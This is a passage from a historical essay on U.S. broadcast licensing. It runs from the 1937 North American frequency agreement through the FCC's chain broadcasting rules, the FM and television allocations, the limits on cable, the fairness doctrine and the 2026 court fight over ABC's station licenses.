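Every country could use the regional and local channels if it followed the limits on power and interference. On the clear channels, each country had priority for a stated number of stations. The United States had 63, Mexico 15, Canada 14 and Cuba 9, and the Dominican Republic, Haiti and Newfoundland had four between them. Thirteen of Mexico's 15 were dominant stations, the kind other countries had to protect over long distances. Six of these were in the highest class, which could use 50,000 watts or more and was entitled to protection from interference throughout its own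 country. One of the six was in Mexico City on 730 kHz, which had been an exclusively Canadian channel.

The rules also restricted the methods the border stations had used. All stations had to use the regular channels, 10 kHz apart, which ruled out 735 and 655 kHz. A secondary station could not normally operate at night on another country's best channels unless it was at least 650 miles from that country's border. None of Mexico's 15 reserved places was in Coahuila, the state where Brinkley's station stood.

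Two dominant stations of the smaller class, with 10,000 to 50,000 watts each, could share a channel from different countries. The distance tables would have made this nearly impossible at full power, so the delegates adopted more practical rules. Stations at least 2,800 miles apart needed no special antennas, and at more than 1,800 miles governments would assume no serious interference unless someone proved otherwise. At shorter distances, stations would normally need directional antennas or some other remedy.

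A country that left one of its clear channels unused for a year had to let others use it. Governments had to notify each other of every new station or change, and had 30 days to object. If two plans conflicted, the one whose notice was mailed first took priority. Unresolved disputes could go to arbitration.

The FCC's 1938 annual report, which World Radio History reprints alongside the treaty, told Congress that the United States would not have to give up any stations. The wider band made this easier by giving the delegates ten more channels to share. But the United States had to accept that Mexico was entitled to good channels, an entitlement that the 1924 understanding had not recognized.

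### Ratification and the change of frequencies

The agreement needed ratification by Canada, Cuba, Mexico and the United States. Cuba and the United States had ratified it by the end of June 1938, and Canada deposited its ratification on December 22, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *North American Regional Broadcasting Agreement* (1939). The agreement was to take effect a year after the fourth ratification, which suggests that Mexico, the last to ratify, did so in about March 1940, more than two years after signing. During the delay, the United States and Canada exchanged notes reserving frequencies for 29 small Canadian stations.

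Engineers from the signatory countries settled the remaining conflicts in January 1941. On March 29, at 3 a.m. Eastern time, 802 of the 893 authorized American stations changed frequency, according to the FCC's *Seventh Annual Report* (1941). Most moved slightly up the dial, and the stations on most channels moved together, so each kept the same neighbors. They still had to retune their transmitters and antennas. Radio World estimated that American stations alone needed about 1,550 new crystals, the pieces of quartz that held a transmitter to its frequency. Some stations whose directional antennas were not ready had to reduce their power at night.

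The FCC reported that reception improved mainly where foreign stations had interfered, and on some clear channels where high-power stations now used directional antennas. It had already said that the agreement did not provide for high-power stations just across the Mexican border to continue, according to Broadcasting (1941). A news report of March 28, reprinted in Papers Past's *Changed Wavelengths*, predicted that the agreement would force those stations off the air.

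### Why governments complied

Two stations of similar power on the same channel interfere with each other, so a government that allows one of its stations to interfere with a foreign one usually harms some of its own listeners. This risk did not restrain XER, because its owner wanted American listeners and WSB's 5,000 watts could interfere little with a 75,000-watt station. After 1937, Mexico had 13 dominant stations that a powerful American transmitter could disrupt, so the risk to the two countries was much more equal.

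Cheating was also easy to detect, because listeners had to be able to find a broadcaster's station and interference usually caused an audible whistle. In earlier disputes each station could blame the other, but once both had assigned frequencies, a measurement could show which one was off its frequency. The agreement limited the frequency error for all stations to 20 cycles from 1942, and governments promised to silence stations during tests if necessary. By 1941 the FCC could also locate an unidentified transmitter by comparing bearings from several monitoring stations.

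A government that suffered interference could license a station on the offender's channel without waiting for an arbitrator, and each side knew that the other could do the same. A government could also withdraw from the agreement on a year's notice, but it would then lose its protected channels, and none of the larger countries could run a national service without any.

National licensing allowed the United States to comply with frequency agreements. In 1926, American officials could not have kept a promise to Canada, because they had no power to move a station. In 1941, the FCC moved nine-tenths of the country's stations in one night. It did not have to buy their old frequencies, because no station owned one. If courts had recognized ownership by first use, as one did in the Oak Leaves case, the government might have had to compensate hundreds of owners or persuade them to move.

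These incentives took years to produce an agreement because Mexico first had to receive channels worth protecting. Other motives may have helped, since the FCC associated the Havana conference with the "good neighbor" policy toward Latin America, and the record of ratifications does not show why Mexico finally went ahead. But the whistles were just as audible in 1932, so the earlier failure is hard to explain without Mexico's exclusion.

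The agreement governed frequencies, power and interference but had no rules about programs, so a station in Baja California on one of Mexico's own channels could still broadcast in English to listeners in California. It lasted only five years. When the governments negotiated a replacement in 1949, they had to suspend the talks while Cuba and the United States tried to settle their differences, according to the ITU's *The Third North American Regional Broadcasting Agreement*.

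## The breakup of NBC and the treatment of new rivals, 1938 to 1980

On May 2, 1941, the FCC adopted rules restricting the business practices of the two largest radio networks. One rule would have made NBC give up one of its two networks.

Critics of American broadcast licensing often treat it as a case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The FRC's early choices gave them good evidence, since General Order 40 had left most of the best channels with stations that joined NBC or CBS. The 1941 rules are the best evidence against this view. In later decisions on FM radio, television and cable, the FCC was much easier on established companies. But a decision that helps an established company can still have a sound reason, so the evidence of capture in each case depends on how well the FCC's stated reason held up and whether the agency passed over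 a workable alternative.

### How the networks bound their stations

A network sent programs to stations over telephone lines and sold advertisers time on all the stations together. NBC and CBS owned some stations, but most were affiliates, which other companies owned and which had contracts with a network. In March 1938 the FCC opened an inquiry into these arrangements. A committee of three commissioners held hearings and reported in June 1940, and the full commission published its findings in May 1941.

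At the end of 1938, 267 of the country's 660 commercial stations belonged to the NBC and CBS networks, according to the FCC's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941). That count understates the two companies' position, because the 267 included 50 of the 52 clear-channel stations and had more than 85 percent of the country's nighttime transmitting power. Network programs on NBC and CBS brought in 44 percent of the industry's revenue from selling time, and other sales by the stations they owned or operated added 7 percent. Their only national competitor, the Mutual Broadcasting System, had about 2 percent of that revenue. Mutual was a cooperative formed in 1934 and owned at first by WGN in Chicago and WOR in Newark.

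Most NBC and CBS contracts barred the affiliate from carrying any other national network. This mattered because fewer than 30 of the 92 cities with more than 100,000 people had four or more full-time stations. If every station in a city had an exclusive contract, a new network could not reach that city, even when the stations had hours to spare. Mutual had no access to 45 cities of more than 50,000 people.

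The contracts bound the station for five years, but the network could leave on a year's notice. NBC had used one-year contracts until 1936. Its vice president for station relations testified that NBC switched to longer ones because competitors were prepared to wait out the year and then take its stations.

Under a clause called option time, a network could claim an affiliate's hours on 28 days' notice. CBS had an option on the whole day, and NBC usually had one on about eight and a half hours, including the best evening hours. An NBC sales executive testified that an advertiser needed about 13 weeks on the air to see results, but a station could promise a local sponsor only four weeks in the optioned hours. The networks left much of this time unused. In 1938 CBS filled 39 percent of the optioned hours on its main stations with sponsored programs, and NBC's weaker network, the Blue, filled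 19 percent.

In October 1939 Mutual had exclusive rights to broadcast the World Series and tried to buy time on NBC and CBS affiliates. The two networks told the affiliates to respect their contracts, and the FCC concluded that thousands of people missed the games as a result.

NBC's best defense was that its heavy spending on unsponsored programs built up each affiliate's audience, and that a rival should not be able to sell advertising to that audience. The commission answered that NBC had supplied such programs for about ten years without an exclusivity clause. This is less conclusive than it looks, because Mutual did not exist for most of that time and NBC had little to fear from a rival using its stations. A better answer was that affiliates already compensated NBC for the unsponsored programs under their contracts, by carrying some sponsored programming for free.

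Both networks also asked for protection as pioneers. NBC complained that the rules would make it "easier to reap where NBC has sown". A similar argument had helped General Electric win back WGY's evening hours in 1929, but the FCC rejected the networks' version. A station license gave no permanent right, so a network built on other people's licenses could hardly have a stronger claim. The commission also turned down Mutual's proposal to restrict exclusive contracts only in cities with three or fewer comparable stations. It thought the proposal would help Mutual against NBC and CBS while protecting all three from a newcomer.

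### The eight rules

The FCC wrote every rule as a ground for refusing a license. It softened three of them and suspended a fourth in October 1941.

| Rule | The FCC would refuse a license to a station that | Change in October 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.101 | Had a contract keeping it from carrying other networks' programs | None |
| 3.102 | Kept its network from offering programs it had turned down to another local station, or any program to a station elsewhere | The station could have first call on programs in its area |
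| 3.103 | Had bound itself to a network for more than one year | Limit raised to two years |
| 3.104 | Had to keep its hours open for the network | Limited options allowed, on 56 days' notice |
| 3.105 | Could not reject unsuitable network programs or replace them with something of outstanding importance | None |
| 3.106 | Belonged to a network that already had a station in the area, or that wanted one where good stations were very scarce | None |
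| 3.107 | Was affiliated with a company running two networks at once in the same territory | Suspended indefinitely |
| 3.108 | Faced a penalty for setting its own rates for non-network advertising | None |

The commission aimed Rule 3.107 at NBC, which ran the Red and Blue networks. In 1938 the Red had about three-quarters of NBC's sponsored programs. The commission thought the Blue shielded the Red from competition by occupying a second good station in many cities. In Milwaukee and Toledo, for example, both NBC networks had outlets and Mutual had none. NBC argued that the Red and the Blue competed with each other. The commission compared this to one company owning all the drugstores in a city and running a separate sales campaign for each.

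The vote was five to two. Part of Craven and Case's dissent, *Additional Views* (1941), dealt with the industry's economic stability. CBS warned in a pamphlet for listeners, advertisers, churches and schools, *What the New Radio Rules Mean* (1941), that stations that did not comply would forfeit their licenses. NBC's president, Niles Trammell, presented his objections to a Senate committee in June, predicting "drastic changes in the American system of broadcasting" (*Statement*, 1941).

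### Regulating networks through station licenses

The Communications Act of 1934 did not require networks to have licenses, and it gave the FCC no express power over their contracts with stations. But each affiliate needed a broadcast license, which at that time lasted one year. If a station would lose its license for signing a forbidden contract, no prudent owner would sign one. The FCC could therefore change NBC's business without giving NBC an order.

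The FCC justified this with an engineering comparison. It could refuse to renew the license of a station that had an excellent transmitter site but an inefficient antenna, even if the station's signal was as strong as those of other stations with the same power, because a better antenna would reach more people. Similarly, the commission reasoned, a network affiliate might serve its listeners well but could serve them better if its contract left it free to choose programs. The comparison is reasonable as law, but it makes the problem look easier than it was. The commission could only predict that competition among networks would improve programs, without the kind of calculation an engineer can make about a better antenna.

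The Act also let the commission make "special regulations applicable to radio stations engaged in chain broadcasting". Congress had copied those words from the Radio Act of 1927. Senator Dill, who managed the 1927 bill in the Senate, had said they were meant to deal with companies building chains "without let or hindrance".

### The Supreme Court's decision

NBC and CBS sued on October 30, 1941, and the Supreme Court upheld the rules on May 10, 1943. The Motion Picture Herald (1943) reported a vote of five to two, with Justices Hugo Black and Wiley Rutledge not taking part. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote the majority opinion in *National Broadcasting Co. v. U. S.* (1943).

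The networks mainly argued that Congress had given the commission power only over engineering. They cited an early Senate draft of the clause on chain broadcasting, which had mentioned power and wavelengths. Frankfurter replied that Congress had replaced that draft with more general words, and that the Senate committee had understood even the earlier version to give "complete authority" over chains. He said the networks wanted the Court to see the commission as "a kind of traffic officer" who kept stations from interfering with each other. In his view, the Act also made the commission responsible for deciding what the traffic should consist of. The commission could not choose between two qualified applicants for a channel just by preventing interference. A town with room for only two stations could also get poor service without any interference, for instance if one owner held both licenses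 and broadcast the same program on both.

The networks also argued that only the Attorney General and the courts could enforce the antitrust laws. Frankfurter answered that the commission was considering restraints on competition to judge how well a station could serve the public, not to punish antitrust violations. He followed the Nelson Brothers decision in holding that the public-interest test was definite enough, and declined to consider whether the rules were wise.

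On the First Amendment, Frankfurter reasoned that radio "inherently is not available to all", so the government had to refuse some people who wanted to use it, and no licensing system could exist if every refusal violated free speech. He added that the case would be "wholly different" if the commission had chosen among applicants by their political, economic or social views. The free-speech claim was weak on these facts, because the rules gave each station a wider choice of programs and did not favor any opinion. Frankfurter was less careful about the history. He wrote that in the months before the 1927 Act, "with everybody on the air, nobody could be heard", which is more than the surviving evidence supports.

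Justice Frank Murphy dissented, joined by Justice Owen Roberts. Murphy thought that the network contracts might well need regulating, but that Congress had not told the FCC to do it. He noted that the commission had drawn general conclusions about an industry when the Act required it to examine individual applications. He was especially reluctant to infer powers over a medium that rivaled the press, and he pointed to Europe, where governments had used radio as a weapon. He also relied on Roberts's opinion for the Court in the Sanders Brothers case, three years earlier, which said that the Act "does not essay to regulate the business of the licensee".

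Murphy had a good point about the statute, since the commission was using its power over stations to reorganize companies that Congress had not told it to license. But general rules had an advantage over deciding each renewal separately, because station owners could read them and change their contracts in time. The stations that the FRC challenged in 1928 had received its statement of principles only after their hearings.

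The ruling alarmed the broadcasters' trade association, the NAB. Its *Special Legislative Bulletins* (1943) claimed that the industry's lawyers "can find no limits" in the ruling on the commission's control of programs and business. This claim ignored Frankfurter's remark about applicants' views, but the opinion did give the commission wide discretion.

### The sale of the Blue Network

By the time the Court ruled, NBC's owner, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), was already preparing to sell the Blue network, which it had made a separate company in January 1942. The FCC had suspended its rule against running two networks, which spared RCA a forced sale. But RCA was also under pressure from the Justice Department, which had filed antitrust suits against NBC and CBS at the end of 1941.

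In July 1943 RCA agreed to sell the Blue for $8 million to Edward Noble, who had made his fortune from Life Savers candy. Noble got the network's contracts and three stations: WJZ in New York, WENR in Chicago and KGO in San Francisco. He had to sell WMCA, a New York station he already owned. At the hearing on the transfer, FCC Chairman James Fly questioned him about the Blue's practice of refusing to sell time to labor unions, and Noble promised to consider such requests with an open mind. The commission approved the sale in October.

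Noble renamed the network the American Broadcasting Company (ABC), whose licenses were in dispute in 2026. ABC remained weaker than NBC and CBS for decades. A merger with United Paramount Theatres in 1953 gave it money for television, but it did not lead the evening ratings for a full season until 1976–77.

The sale increased competition without adding a network. Four companies now ran the four national radio networks that three had run before. The FCC also let NBC and CBS keep most of the stations they owned, partly because it and the FRC had approved the acquisitions. The other rules shifted bargaining power from the networks to station owners, who were themselves established licensees. But an agency that served its largest licensees would hardly have adopted these rules and defended them through two years of litigation. The chain broadcasting case is therefore strong evidence against capture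 by the networks, but weaker evidence against favoritism toward existing stations.

### What a place on the air was worth

Broadcasting licenses were free, so a company that obtained a good one could keep any extra profit that came from the scarcity of channels. The FCC's figures allow a rough estimate of that profit. In 1938 NBC earned $3,434,301 on tangible property of $4,284,032, a return of 80 percent, and CBS earned 71 percent. If an ordinary return was 10 percent, NBC's buildings and equipment would account for about $430,000 of its earnings, leaving about $3 million that they don't explain.

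Only part of that $3 million came from NBC's access to scarce channels that others could not use. The networks described themselves as service businesses that depended on talent and salesmanship, and a successful advertising agency can also earn a great deal with few physical assets. But high profits in advertising attract new agencies, while a new network could not get enough good stations.

The price of the Blue supports the same conclusion. Noble paid almost twice the value of all NBC's tangible property five years earlier, and he got only its weaker network and three of its ten stations. The price also covered contracts and goodwill, and wartime growth in advertising had raised it, so the gap is an upper limit on the value of scarcity.

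Earnings also varied greatly among stations:

| Stations in 1938 | Number | Net operating income | Average per station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned or operated by NBC or CBS | 23 | $4,958,289 | $215,600 |
| Affiliated with a network but not owned or operated by NBC or CBS | 327 | $9,696,156 | $29,700 |
| Unaffiliated | 310 | −$149,107 | −$480 |

A license alone was evidently not worth much, since the average unaffiliated station lost money. The valuable licenses were for high power, evening hours and a large city, which also attracted networks. The averages don't show how much of a station's value came from its channel and how much from the network's programs, but they do show why an owner with both would want to keep newcomers out.

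### Sanders Brothers and injury to existing stations

In 1936 the *Telegraph Herald*, a newspaper in Dubuque, Iowa, applied to build a radio station. WKBB, a station across the Mississippi in East Dubuque, Illinois, was also asking to move its transmitter to Dubuque. It objected to the newspaper's application, arguing that the city could not support two stations. The FCC found that the stations would not interfere with each other and granted both applications. The D.C. court reversed the newspaper's grant because the commission had not properly considered the financial harm to WKBB.

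The Supreme Court restored the grant in March 1940. Roberts wrote that economic injury to a rival was not a "separate and independent" reason to refuse a license. If it were, the commission's job would be to grant monopolies. Congress had rejected that in the Act and left broadcasters, unlike railroads, to compete.

This was a clear defeat for incumbents on the main question, and the FCC had argued for the newcomer. But the Court also held that a station likely to suffer financially could appeal against a competitor's license, on the theory that it might be the only party with enough interest to point out the commission's legal errors. An incumbent could therefore delay a rival with litigation, even though its own losses were not a ground for winning.

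The D.C. court gave incumbents another argument in 1958. A station in Carrollton, Georgia, had objected to a new one in Bremen, about 12 miles away, claiming that the area had too little advertising for both. In *Carroll Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*, the court held that the commission had to consider the claim if the competition might reduce service to the public, as it would if both stations closed or earned too little to produce decent programs.

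The distinction between harm to a station and harm to its listeners is sound in principle, but an incumbent could describe almost any loss of revenue as a threat to its news or public-service programs. Existing stations seldom succeeded in blocking a license this way, but a small applicant might have to pay for a hearing before it could build anything. The FCC abandoned the doctrine in 1988. The doctrine shows that incumbents could gain from the public-interest test whether or not the regulator wanted them to. It is poor evidence that the commission was captured, because a court had imposed it over the commission's objection.

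### The FM band

Ordinary stations used amplitude modulation (AM), which varied the strength of their carrier wave. In the early 1930s Edwin Armstrong, an independent inventor, developed a system that varied the wave's frequency instead. Frequency modulation (FM) produced much less static and better sound. In 1940 the FCC gave FM 40 channels from 42 to 50 MHz, including space taken from one television channel, although RCA was promoting television. By the end of the Second World War, about 50 FM stations were on the air and the public had roughly 400,000 FM receivers.

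In June 1945 the commission decided to move FM to a band starting at 88 MHz. Old sets could not receive the new frequencies, so listeners needed new receivers or converters and stations needed new transmitters. The commission's reason was skywave interference. Signals near 45 MHz normally pass through the upper atmosphere into space, but Kenneth Norton, a government engineer, predicted that they would travel long distances when sunspot activity next peaked. Stations hundreds of miles apart on the same channel would then interfere with each other.

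Armstrong disputed the prediction, and the industry's technical panel on FM had recommended keeping the service near its old frequencies. Norton's forecast for the most important reflecting layer turned out much too pessimistic. Armstrong's supporters also asked why the commission gave part of the vacated band to television, whose pictures are more sensitive to interference than FM sound.

The delay benefited AM station owners, the networks, and companies that wanted to sell television sets before FM became established. The FCC, whose chairman, Paul Porter, had previously been a lawyer for CBS, also adopted much of a CBS plan that limited most FM stations to the area around one city. Armstrong had wanted more powerful stations on high ground, which could have passed programs to one another without telephone lines, making it cheaper to start a network.

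These facts suggest capture, but the move itself is moderate evidence of it at best. Another kind of skywave, which appears mainly in summer, did interfere with television on frequencies close to the old FM band. The move also raised the number of FM channels from 40 to 100, which made more room for newcomers and the reserved educational channels. FM had other troubles in the late 1940s. The FCC licensed hundreds of new AM stations, television drew the public's attention, and many FM stations belonged to AM owners who repeated their AM programs. The limit on coverage is better evidence of favoritism, because it followed a network's proposal and restricted what a rival network could do.

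### The television allocations of 1952

The FCC stopped accepting new television stations in September 1948 because existing ones were interfering with each other over greater distances than its engineers had expected. During the freeze, which lasted until April 1952, only 108 stations got on the air, most of them affiliates of NBC or CBS, and the public bought more than 15 million sets.

The commission then published a national table of 2,053 channel assignments in 1,291 communities. It put 617 of the assignments in the very high frequency (VHF) band and the other 1,436, or 70 percent, in the ultra high frequency (UHF) band. Existing sets needed a converter to receive UHF signals, which also covered less ground at the same power. In many cities the table mixed the two bands, so a new UHF station had to compete for advertisers with a VHF station that every viewer could already watch.

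The FCC wanted every part of the country to receive at least one station and as many towns as possible to have their own. DuMont, a set manufacturer with a small network, had proposed putting more VHF stations in the large cities, which would have made room for a third and fourth network but left smaller towns with fewer local stations. Under the commission's plan, many important cities had only two or three VHF stations, and NBC and CBS usually had first choice of them. DuMont's network closed in the mid-1950s. ABC, which the FCC had helped create in 1943, was also among the companies the plan hurt most. It survived, but often had to rely on UHF stations or part-time arrangements.

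The owners of the 108 stations gained most because their VHF licenses became very valuable, while fewer than 100 commercial UHF stations were on the air in 1960. But the stated goal was sincere enough, and it was popular with members of Congress whose towns would get channels. Moving all television to UHF would have treated every owner equally, but it would also have made millions of new sets obsolete, as the FM decision had done on a smaller scale.

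The attempts to repair the plan provide better evidence of incumbents' influence. Starting in the mid-1950s, the commission considered making some cities all-UHF, so that stations there could compete on equal terms. In 1961 it proposed this for eight cities. The affected VHF stations protested, and members of Congress took their side. In 1962 Congress gave the commission power to require UHF tuners in all new sets, on the understanding that the commission would drop the eight-city plan. The law helped UHF stations gradually as people replaced their televisions, but it put the cost on set buyers and let the VHF owners keep their channels.

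### Limits on cable television

Cable systems began in the late 1940s as shared antennas for towns that could not get a clear television picture. An operator put an antenna on a hill and ran wires to subscribers' homes. Local stations had little reason to object until operators began using microwave relays to import programs from distant cities. The imported programs gave viewers more choice and drew some of them away from local stations.

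In 1959 the FCC decided that it had no authority over most cable systems and saw no need to ask for it. Three years later it refused a permit to Carter Mountain, a company that wanted to relay distant stations by microwave to cable systems in Wyoming. The commission reasoned that a small station in the area might lose its audience and close, leaving people outside the towns, whom cable did not reach, without local television. The D.C. court upheld the refusal in 1963. This was the Carroll argument, but now the commission itself raised it against the newcomer.

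In 1966 the FCC extended its rules to all cable systems. Each had to carry the local stations and could not import a program on the day a local station showed it. In the 100 largest television markets, where most Americans lived, a system could not import distant stations unless it showed at a hearing that doing so would serve the public. The Supreme Court upheld the commission's authority in *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.* (1968), because controlling cable was "reasonably ancillary" to regulating broadcasting. As with the networks in 1941, the commission had gained power over companies that did not hold station licenses because it was responsible for stations.

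The commission gave two main reasons for the limits. It wanted to protect local stations, especially the struggling UHF stations that its own 1952 plan had put at a disadvantage, and it thought cable competed unfairly because operators sold access to programs without paying the owners. The complaint about unfair competition had merit until Congress required cable systems to pay copyright fees in a 1976 law. The concern for local stations rested on a forecast, and the commission imposed the limits in the largest cities, where stations were richest, without much evidence that cable would close any of them.

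New rules in 1972 let cable systems carry a limited number of distant stations. The rules closely followed a compromise that the White House had helped to arrange among broadcasters, cable companies and program owners. Viewers had no comparable representation. The FCC separately restricted the films and sports that cable channels could sell to subscribers, to keep popular programs on free television. In 1977 the D.C. court struck down those restrictions in *Home Box Office v. FCC* because the commission had not shown a real danger that free television would lose such programs. The court also criticized the interested companies for extensively lobbying commissioners in private during the proceeding.

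Cable provides the strongest evidence of capture among these cases. Cable television does not use up broadcast channels, so the original reason for limiting the number of stations did not apply. The restrictions on cable mainly benefited existing broadcasters, and the FCC based them on predictions of harm that it had barely tested. A sincere wish to save local and UHF stations explains part of the policy, but subsidizing weak stations would have served that aim without denying cable viewers more channels. When the commission's economists finally studied the question in the late 1970s, they concluded that imported stations did little damage to local ones. The FCC repealed the limits on distant signals in July 1980.

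## Broadcast licenses and speech from 1941 to the ABC case of 2026

After the cases of John Brinkley and Robert Shuler, regulators seldom closed a station over its programs, but they could still influence what stations broadcast. In January 1941, for example, the FCC effectively banned radio editorials, even though it ruled in favor of the station that had aired them.

### From a ban on editorials to a duty of fairness

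In 1937 and 1938, the Boston station WAAB broadcast editorials that supported candidates and took sides on public questions, but it stopped after the FCC began asking about them. The Mayflower Broadcasting Corporation then applied for WAAB's frequency. The FCC rejected Mayflower, partly because it lacked the money to run a station, and renewed WAAB's license after the owners promised to broadcast no more editorials. The commission said that a station had to present all sides of important questions, and that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate".

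Other owners learned from the Mayflower decision that editorials might endanger a license renewal, though no statute banned them. In 1949 the commission reversed itself and let owners express opinions, but it required stations to devote a reasonable amount of time to public issues and to give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to be heard. These two duties became known as the Fairness Doctrine.

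The fairness doctrine was looser than the equal-opportunities rule for political candidates, because a station could balance its coverage over many programs and choose the speakers itself. In 1963 the FCC added that if a station sold time to one side, it might have to give the other side time for free. The FCC's 1967 rule on personal attacks was stricter. A station had to notify the person attacked within a week, supply a script, tape or summary, and offer a chance to reply.

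### Red Lion and the scarcity argument

In November 1964 WGCB, a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a talk by the evangelist Billy James Hargis. Hargis said that Fred Cook, who had written a book attacking Senator Barry Goldwater, had lost a newspaper job for making false charges and had worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook asked for free airtime to reply. The station wanted him to pay, but the FCC ordered it to give him the airtime whether or not he paid.

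The Supreme Court upheld the order without dissent in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). Justice Byron White reasoned that more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, so the government had to turn some of them away, and nobody could have the same unlimited right to broadcast that everyone has to speak or print. Congress could have divided each frequency's hours among several users, he wrote, as regulators had often done in the 1920s. Giving one owner the whole day but requiring him to let others reply was a milder restriction. White concluded that the rights of viewers and listeners were "paramount".

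This is a good argument for a right of reply, since Cook was asking for a small part of something the government could have divided, but a much weaker one for letting officials decide which opinions deserve a license. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers. The courts had distinguished just as sharply between broadcasting and print in the early 1930s, in the cases of Shuler's station and Near's newspaper.

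The broadcasters in *Red Lion* warned that owners would avoid controversy to escape demands for free time. White called this danger speculative, but said the Court could reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced coverage.

### More voices or less controversy

Supporters of the fairness doctrine could cite its application to cigarette advertising. In 1967 the FCC ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements had to give significant time to the case against smoking. Stations were unlikely to volunteer to broadcast messages that hurt such large advertisers. Smoking per adult fell for three years, then rose slightly after Congress banned cigarette advertisements from the air in 1971 and stations no longer had to run the replies. Other things also influenced smoking, but the pattern suggests that the messages helped reduce it.

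Black viewers and the United Church of Christ complained that WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, promoted segregation and kept opposing views off the air. The FCC gave the station a one-year renewal in 1965 and refused to let the viewers take part as parties. The D.C. Circuit ordered the commission to hear them, and in 1969 it threw out WLBT's license. The fairness duty gave the viewers a legal argument, but they needed a court to make the FCC act on it.

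Opponents had evidence that stations avoided controversy. KREM-TV in Spokane reportedly spent about $20,000 and 480 hours of staff time successfully answering a complaint about its support for a local bond issue. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, found that Democratic organizers in the 1960s had monitored right-wing stations and demanded reply time, hoping to make right-wing programs too expensive to carry. Cook had cooperated with them. A small station that sold its airtime cheaply could spend more answering one complaint than it earned from the program.

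Hazlett and David Sosa later found that the share of AM stations with news, talk or public-affairs formats rose from about 7 percent in 1987, when the FCC dropped the doctrine, to more than a quarter in 1995. This fits the view that the doctrine had discouraged such programs. But music was already moving to FM, which left AM owners looking for something else to broadcast, and cheap satellite distribution made national talk shows possible. The count also doesn't show whether a listener to any one station heard more than one side.

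The fairness doctrine probably had both effects. It helped most when an organized group wanted to answer something a station had good commercial reasons to broadcast anyway, such as cigarette advertising. It did the most harm to programs that earned little, because an owner could drop them with almost no loss.

### The end of the doctrine

Mark Fowler, whom President Reagan made chairman of the FCC in 1981, wanted to treat broadcasters much more like newspapers. In 1985 the commission reported that the fairness doctrine discouraged coverage of controversial issues and that the growth of other media had made it unnecessary. Congress passed a bill in 1987 to put the doctrine into law, but Reagan vetoed it. That August, in a case about a Syracuse station's advertisements for a nuclear plant, the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine and said it was unconstitutional.

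The D.C. court upheld the decision in 1989 on the narrower ground that the FCC could reasonably find the doctrine contrary to the public interest. *Red Lion* therefore remained good law, as did the public-interest test on which the FCC had based the doctrine, and a later commission could still use that test against programs it disliked.

### Kimmel and the early renewal order

FCC chairman Brendan Carr invoked the test in September 2025. ABC's late-night host Jimmy Kimmel had made remarks about President Trump's supporters after the assassination of conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said in an interview that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way" and that companies could act on Kimmel or there would be more work for the FCC. ABC (2026) later relied on that remark in its complaint. Nexstar and Sinclair, which owned many ABC affiliates, dropped the show, and ABC suspended it.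 Kimmel returned on September 23, according to the free-speech group FIRE. Lawfare attributes the reversal by Disney, ABC's owner, to pressure from civil society and Congress.

The FCC had taken no formal action over Kimmel's remarks, but since March 2025 it had been investigating diversity practices at ABC and its parent company, Disney. On April 27, 2026, Trump called for Kimmel's firing over a skit about the First Lady. The next day, the commission's Media Bureau told the eight television stations ABC owns to apply for renewal within 30 days, although their licenses were due to expire between 2028 and 2031. The FCC's *Order* (2026) is three paragraphs long and mentions no program. It cites an investigation of possible violations, including unlawful discrimination, and invokes a rule that allows early renewal when "essential to the proper conduct of an investigation".

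The FCC (2026) said in a public notice that it was examining whether Disney had hired, promoted or paid people on the basis of race or sex. It also set out the modern renewal test, under which it must renew an eight-year license if the station has served the public interest, has committed no serious violations and has no smaller violations that together form a pattern of abuse. Since 1996 the commission has not been allowed to compare a station with a rival applicant, which the FRC did in 1928, so an owner with a clean record can normally expect renewal.

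That week, the bureau also called in the licenses of an owner of low-power stations for early review over possible unauthorized transfers of control, according to *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, nevertheless objected to the ABC order and said that the FCC should not be the "speech police".

### The injunction of November 2026

ABC, Disney and the eight stations sued the FCC in federal court in Washington on August 18, 2026. They argued that the FCC was using the employment investigation as a pretext to punish them for their programs. Fowler gave a declaration supporting their motion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. The FCC replied that a district judge could not hear the case because Congress lets only the courts of appeals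 review FCC orders.

On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan refused to dismiss the suit and granted a preliminary injunction. It bars the FCC from "any continuing or further action" against the stations in the early renewal proceedings while the case continues. The commission cannot send the licenses to an evidentiary hearing, as Freedom Bunker's *Biden Judge Freezes Carr’s War On ABC* (2026) reports. It can still investigate ABC by other means.

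AliKhan found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation. According to CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses*, she counted at least 11 times that Trump had publicly urged the FCC to take away ABC's licenses, and she wrote that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders". The FCC issued its order one day after the president complained. It also chose its harshest tool, which it had not used in more than fifty years, and conceded that it had other ways to order a hearing. Government lawyers said that ABC had given investigators inadequate answers. That could justify demanding more documents, but it hardly explains why the commission needed eight renewal applications at once.

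Many headlines quoted the judge's remark that this was "not a close case". Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses* places the phrase in her discussion of whether an injunction would serve the public interest, so it was not a comment on every issue. She has not made a final finding of retaliation or decided whether ABC discriminated against employees.

ABC had also asked her to forbid "any actions, formal or informal, to coerce or threaten" the network over its editorial choices. She declined because ABC had not specified the future actions or the harm they would do. Injunctions are normally limited in this way, but this one did not bar the FCC from using the kind of pressure Carr had applied in September 2025, before the renewal proceedings began.

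The FCC called the injunction "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law". Within days, Carr said the commission would appeal and was acting against broadcasters on "dozens of different fronts", according to TV Technology's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review*. He told CNBC that ABC should have gone to an appeals court, as CinemaBlend's *The FCC Still Has ABC And Jimmy Kimmel In Its Sights* reports. This may be his best argument. In 1976 a federal judge in Los Angeles found that an earlier FCC chairman had unlawfully pressured the networks into reserving early-evening hours for family programs. An appeals court threw out that ruling three years later because the FCC should have considered the complaint first.

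### Carr's bargain and the decline of scarcity

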